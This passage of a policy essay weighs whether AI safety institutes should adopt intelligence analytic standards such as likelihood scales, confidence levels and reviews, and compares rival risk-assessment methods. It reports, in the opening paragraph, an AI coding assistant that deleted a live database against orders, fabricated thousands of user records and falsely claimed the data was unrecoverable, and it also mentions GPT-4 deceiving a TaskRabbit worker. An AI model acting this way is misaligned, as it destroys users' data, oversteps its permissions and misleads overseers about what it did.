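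The paper leaves open which level applies today, and one of its own cases shows how hard that would be to decide. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite orders to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three of their indicators in this incident. Their definition of Level 4 ("severe") mentions widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but doesn't make clear whether all four are required. If one is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025, but if all four are required, this counts as an isolated incident, which is Level 2.

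Some accounts of GPT-4 lying to a TaskRabbit worker present the model as choosing deception for itself and leave out the researcher who suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The tradecraft standards on sources and alternatives are meant to catch this kind of omission, so a warning system for AI risk would need to be built on similar standards.

Other proposals aim to give everyone the same evidence. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino) proposes that the ODNI combine intelligence on AI threats with test results from CAISI (now CAISSI). It would also tie indicators to agreed responses, such as tighter export controls. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), by Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Companies and agencies would share classified information there, starting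 with biological threats. Hersman points to June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for more than two weeks, and calls this a "pickup game" in which the two sides had no shared factual basis.

Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, proposes something close to an analytic product. A council of intelligence officials and technical leaders from AI companies would meet weekly and write a secret assessment of which scenarios seem plausible, what supports or contradicts each one, and what the members still don't know. One senior White House official would then have to decide what to do. But the council would look for the "most dangerous plausible story", which may be far from the most probable one, and would also recommend actions. Under ICD 203,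 the members would have to state how probable the story was and keep their policy preferences out of that judgment. The company members would also be judging evidence about their own models.

Congress could get a formal estimate without creating a new body. A House bill from December 2025 would order a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems (AIP, *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025*, 2025), due within 180 days of the bill becoming law (BillTrack50, *China AI Threat Assessment Act*, 2025). ICD 203 would apply to that estimate, so officials would get a standardized assessment of Chinese models but not of American ones.

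*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments evaluate both misuse by enemies and loss of control. It says evaluators should inform the choice between risks and benefits but leave the decision to democratic government, and ICD 203 divides the work in the same way. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends coordinated classified threat assessments too, but it would also use forecasts of AI progress to find regulations to remove. If one office both assessed threats and looked for regulations to remove, its readers would have reason to wonder which task had shaped a forecast.

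None of these proposals would put an AI institute under ICD 203, which binds only the intelligence community. The President, or the Director of National Intelligence and the commerce secretary acting together, could designate CAISI as part of that community under ODNI's terms. This would probably be a mistake, because companies give testers access voluntarily and some would hesitate to let an intelligence agency in. Hersman expects a similar difficulty and would bar the government from using shared threat data to punish the companies that supply it. An institute can adopt the standards without the designation and add its own, as ODNI already allows agencies to do.

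### The case for

A shared vocabulary would matter most if officials acted on Rosen and Covino's plan. The ODNI would then combine intelligence reports, which must use the ICD 203 scale, with evaluations that don't define "probably". Suppose intelligence analysts think it likely that a criminal group will obtain a certain model, and testers think it likely that the group could then break into a hospital's network. If both mean 55 to 80 per cent, the chance of both is between 30 and 64 per cent. If only the analysts define "likely", nobody can calculate the combined chance. The words must also refer to the same event, and evaluators already seem to disagree about what counts as a "hardened" network.

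Separating evidence from judgment would have helped in June. Anthropic called the trigger for the withdrawal a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards that worked only in limited circumstances. Lawfare reports that Anthropic also claimed the same vulnerability was common in openly available models. A tester could check both claims. A finding that first listed what the testers did, how often it worked, and which other models it worked on, and then judged the danger, would have given both sides the same text to argue about.

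Both camps have reason to want measurements reported separately from conclusions. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns of an "edge of panic" in the debate since Anthropic's announcement, while others suspect officials of playing down risks to protect an industry. But readers have to be able to see the measurements. The June 2026 executive order on AI set up classified benchmarking, and FAS argues that this leaves no outside experts able to catch errors.

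A rule on explaining changed judgments should expose political pressure, and the history of the British and American AI institutes is a good test of that claim. The British government renamed its institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department renamed its own in June, and the secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The American institute's new duties included resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

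There is no public evidence that either government told testers to alter a finding, and ministers are entitled to choose which risks their staff study. But ICD 203 would not have required an explanation for the change. Analysts must explain new judgments, and an institute that stops studying bias makes no new judgments about it. An institute could close this gap by adopting a rule that it publish the list of risks it assesses and give a reason whenever it drops one.

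ICD 203 requires analysts to state whether their major judgments are consistent with earlier reports. This rule works better against cruder interference, such as replacing a warning with reassurance after a change of minister, without any new test. But a dishonest author could claim the two reports are consistent, so someone has to compare them.

The complaint channel is the weakest of the four arguments, because the intelligence ombudsman has exposed pressure but has not been able to stop it. Complaints would be easier to prove at institutes than at intelligence agencies, because testers keep logs. An analyst whose "probably" was changed to "could" can only argue about what the evidence supported, but a tester can show, for example, that the model succeeded in 9 of 12 runs and that the published report gives a different number.

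### The case against

No published study has shown that the standards make judgments more accurate, so supporters can't promise that benefit. The other reasons for adoption are unaffected, but an institute that wants better forecasts and can fund only one reform should fund training in probability and the averaging of separate estimates.

Complying with the standards can also take time away from thinking. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the likelihood scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says that the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call to the person who needs it. AI testers, who have little time to spare, may well agree. It would be sensible to apply the standards only to the few judgments on which officials will act. These could include judgments given by phone, since a tester who calls a minister with a warning can afterwards record it and its probability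 in two lines. Even so, if an institute graded its staff on these notes, they would soon start writing them to please the graders.

Another worry is that careful wording hides warnings. A busy minister who reads "unlikely, low confidence" may stop there. In the Oman Observer, a writer who worked in counterterrorism recalls that the signs before the 2001 attacks were visible but nobody assembled them in time, and warns against confusing uncertainty with safety.

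Rosen and Covino's agreed triggers address this problem well. If a government decides in advance to pay for emergency patching whenever the chance of an attack on hospitals exceeds 5 per cent, patching begins even when testers call an attack "unlikely (20–45 per cent)". However, a tester who knows that an estimate of 6 per cent will cost the government £50 million, while 4 per cent will cost nothing, has a motive to skew the estimate, so the institute should record it before anyone discusses the response.

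The gravest AI risks may be rare and without precedent, and the American scale has no term for probabilities below 1 per cent. Adding one would be easy, but judging where an unprecedented event belongs on the scale is much harder. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and worried participants put it at 25 per cent. A new term would let both groups state their views precisely, but would not bring their estimates closer together. The difficulty of estimating such risks is a sound objection to the scale, but it applies to every method of stating them.

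Finally, there may be too few outcomes to score forecasts against. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for forecasts of extinction, but institutes can forecast their own test results. If an institute tested ten models a year and staff answered 20 questions before testing each one, such as "Will it complete the simulated attack in at least half of its runs?", they would have 200 scored forecasts a year. Comparing 200 forecasts made one way with 200 made another would usually reveal a difference in Brier score of about 0.07 or more, but not a much smaller one. That estimate assumes the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about the same model won't be. Skill at predicting test results wouldn't prove skill at predicting disasters, but the scores would show which staff and methods are reliable on questions whose answers become known.

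Intelligence agencies are themselves making AI forecasts that will be hard to score. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that an alliance of these agencies warned in June that AI models capable of cyberattacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away. The warning is unhedged, but the reported version gives no probability, and "months" could mean two or eleven.

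### What rival methods do better

Scored forecasting has stronger evidence behind it than the analytic standards do, since tournaments have shown which practices improve accuracy. Its weakness is the choice of questions. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that the intelligence community's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. It proposes a new programme that would first ask experts which questions would expose their important disagreements. Stebbins and colleagues would use forecasting alongside established tradecraft, which seems right for an institute too, because a probability alone doesn't show an official the evidence behind it.

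Expert panels can address questions that no forecasting tournament can settle, but the result can depend more on how their answers are combined than on the answers themselves. If one expert puts a risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 25 per cent, the simple average is about 13 per cent, while the geometric mean, another common choice, is 1.6 per cent. A panel should therefore publish the spread of its members' estimates, and it should be clear about what those members know. IST (2025) announced a survey of national security professionals on AI timelines and loss of control. The survey will be useful for learning what officials believe, but it will be much weaker evidence about the risk itself.

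A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses an example whose main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it, that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method that treats confidence as a degree of belief in the main claim, which can be expressed as a probability.

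Stating a confidence level for each claim in a safety case shows how doubt accumulates, which a single rating of "moderate confidence" does not. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of two claims, the chance that both are true could be as low as 90 per cent. With ten such claims, it could be as low as 50 per cent. However, a safety case argues for one conclusion, often on behalf of the company that wants to release the model. An institute reviewing one should add a serious argument for the opposite conclusion, which ICD 203 requires and the safety case format does not.

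*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts a method engineers use for nuclear power plants. They break an accident into steps, estimate how often the first occurs and how likely each later step is, and multiply. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, 10 per cent get past its safeguards, 1 per cent of those could then make the weapon, and 10 per cent of those escape detection. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year.

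This method is the best of the rivals for risks below 1 per cent, because it calculates a small number from larger ones that people can discuss separately. But errors in those larger numbers multiply. If each of the three percentages could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.27 attacks a year. Engineers have decades of records on pump failures, but there are few records on people who misuse AI. Unlike a pump, an attacker who fails at one step can also try another way.

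**Belief and Plausibility.** Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability does not separate randomness from ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. The ordinary probability, judged from the three visible faces, is 1/3. For AI, Lohn would have officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

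A combined estimate can depend heavily on whether experts are ignorant about the remaining probability or assign it to safety. Two independent experts might be 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, combining their judgements gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If they assign the rest to safety, Belief falls to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for handling their conflict. An official told only the two percentages could not tell these cases apart, even with a confidence level attached.

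The two extra questions are worth asking, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Lohn concedes that the rules for combining experts' judgements can give strange and varied results, and that the numbers might be less accurate than probabilities, though the main aim is to communicate risk better. Total ignorance also gives every imaginable catastrophe a Plausibility of 1, so a minister can't use the measure to decide which to prepare for. The accompanying probability can also mislead. Lohn divides the evidence for an event by all the evidence for and against it, so 0.001 for and 0.003 against gives 25 per cent, although the expert is 99.6 per cent ignorant.

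A consensus process like the IPCC's has the advantage of legitimacy across borders. Hundreds of scientists assess the research, and governments that have agreed to the summary find it hard to disown later. The International AI Safety Report already does part of this for AI. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and governments approve the summary line by line, which gives them the influence over wording that ICD 203 is meant to prevent. A small panel could work faster and copy only the IPCC's traceable accounts of how authors reached each confidence level.

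### Which parts would transfer

The argument for adoption holds for the tradecraft standards on describing sources, separating evidence from judgment, weighing alternatives and explaining changes in judgment. An institute assessing AI risk would have to add details that intelligence analysts don't need, such as which safeguards were off, how much computing power the testers used and which risks it has stopped studying. It could leave out the standard on visuals, which even trained graders couldn't apply consistently.

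The likelihood scale would work for AI risk assessment if authors print the probability range beside each term and use plain numbers below 1 per cent. It also needs a scale of harm, which ICD 203 lacks, because "unlikely" means little unless the reader knows how serious the event would be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a model, separating lesser incidents from national-level events by an economic threshold that US agencies already use in their Strategic National Risk Assessment.

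Confidence labels don't transfer well to AI risk assessment, but the explanations that accompany them do. Risk scientists report something similar, called strength of knowledge, alongside their estimates. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) stresses that strength of knowledge helps decision makers choose, for instance, whether to gather more data, and does not grade the assessment's quality. An institute that adopted this view would make it easier for staff to admit that their evidence is weak. It would need written criteria, and Lohn's two questions would be a good start.

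Most of the argument for adoption fails for structured techniques, especially the analysis of competing hypotheses. A key assumptions check and separately written lists of possible harms take little enough effort to be worth trying. Someone from outside the testing team needs to run them, because the team is least likely to notice its own assumptions.

**The ombudsman.** An institute's staff need a way to raise complaints outside its ministry. AISI's staff are civil servants, so they can already report breaches of their code, which requires objectivity and impartiality, to the independent Civil Service Commission. The United States would need a new arrangement for CAISI. Rosen and Covino ask Congress to establish CAISI in law with at least $84 million a year, and that law would be the obvious place to create one.

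Reviews transfer to AI risk assessment only if reviewers also check whether judgments came true. Otherwise, they would measure only how well an institute writes its assessments. Outsiders should do some of the reviewing. FAS proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, whose staff can hold security clearances, to assess the government's standards for evaluating AI. Outside scrutiny has some political support. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration in October to require independent testing, though testing a model is different from reviewing the testers' reports.

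An institute could try each part on a small scale before committing to it.

| Part | Cheap test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tradecraft standards | Show officials ten findings, some as published and some rewritten, and ask what the testers measured and what they inferred | Readers of the rewritten versions do no better |
| Likelihood scale | Show officials "remote", a numerical range, or both, and ask what risk they understood | The word alone works as well |
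| Confidence levels | Record them, then see which estimates move most over a year of new tests | Low-confidence estimates move no more than the others |
| Structured techniques | Plant a known fault in an old evaluation and have some teams check assumptions before reviewing it | Those teams find the fault no more often |
| Ombudsman | Rehearse a complaint about a minister | Nobody outside the ministry can act on it |
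| Reviews | Have three people separately grade old reports whose forecasts have come due | Graders disagree, or high grades don't go with better Brier scores |

The last test needs the most material. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published enough forecasts to run it on its own, so they would have to pool their reports, perhaps with the NCSC's, and start writing forecasts that someone can score.
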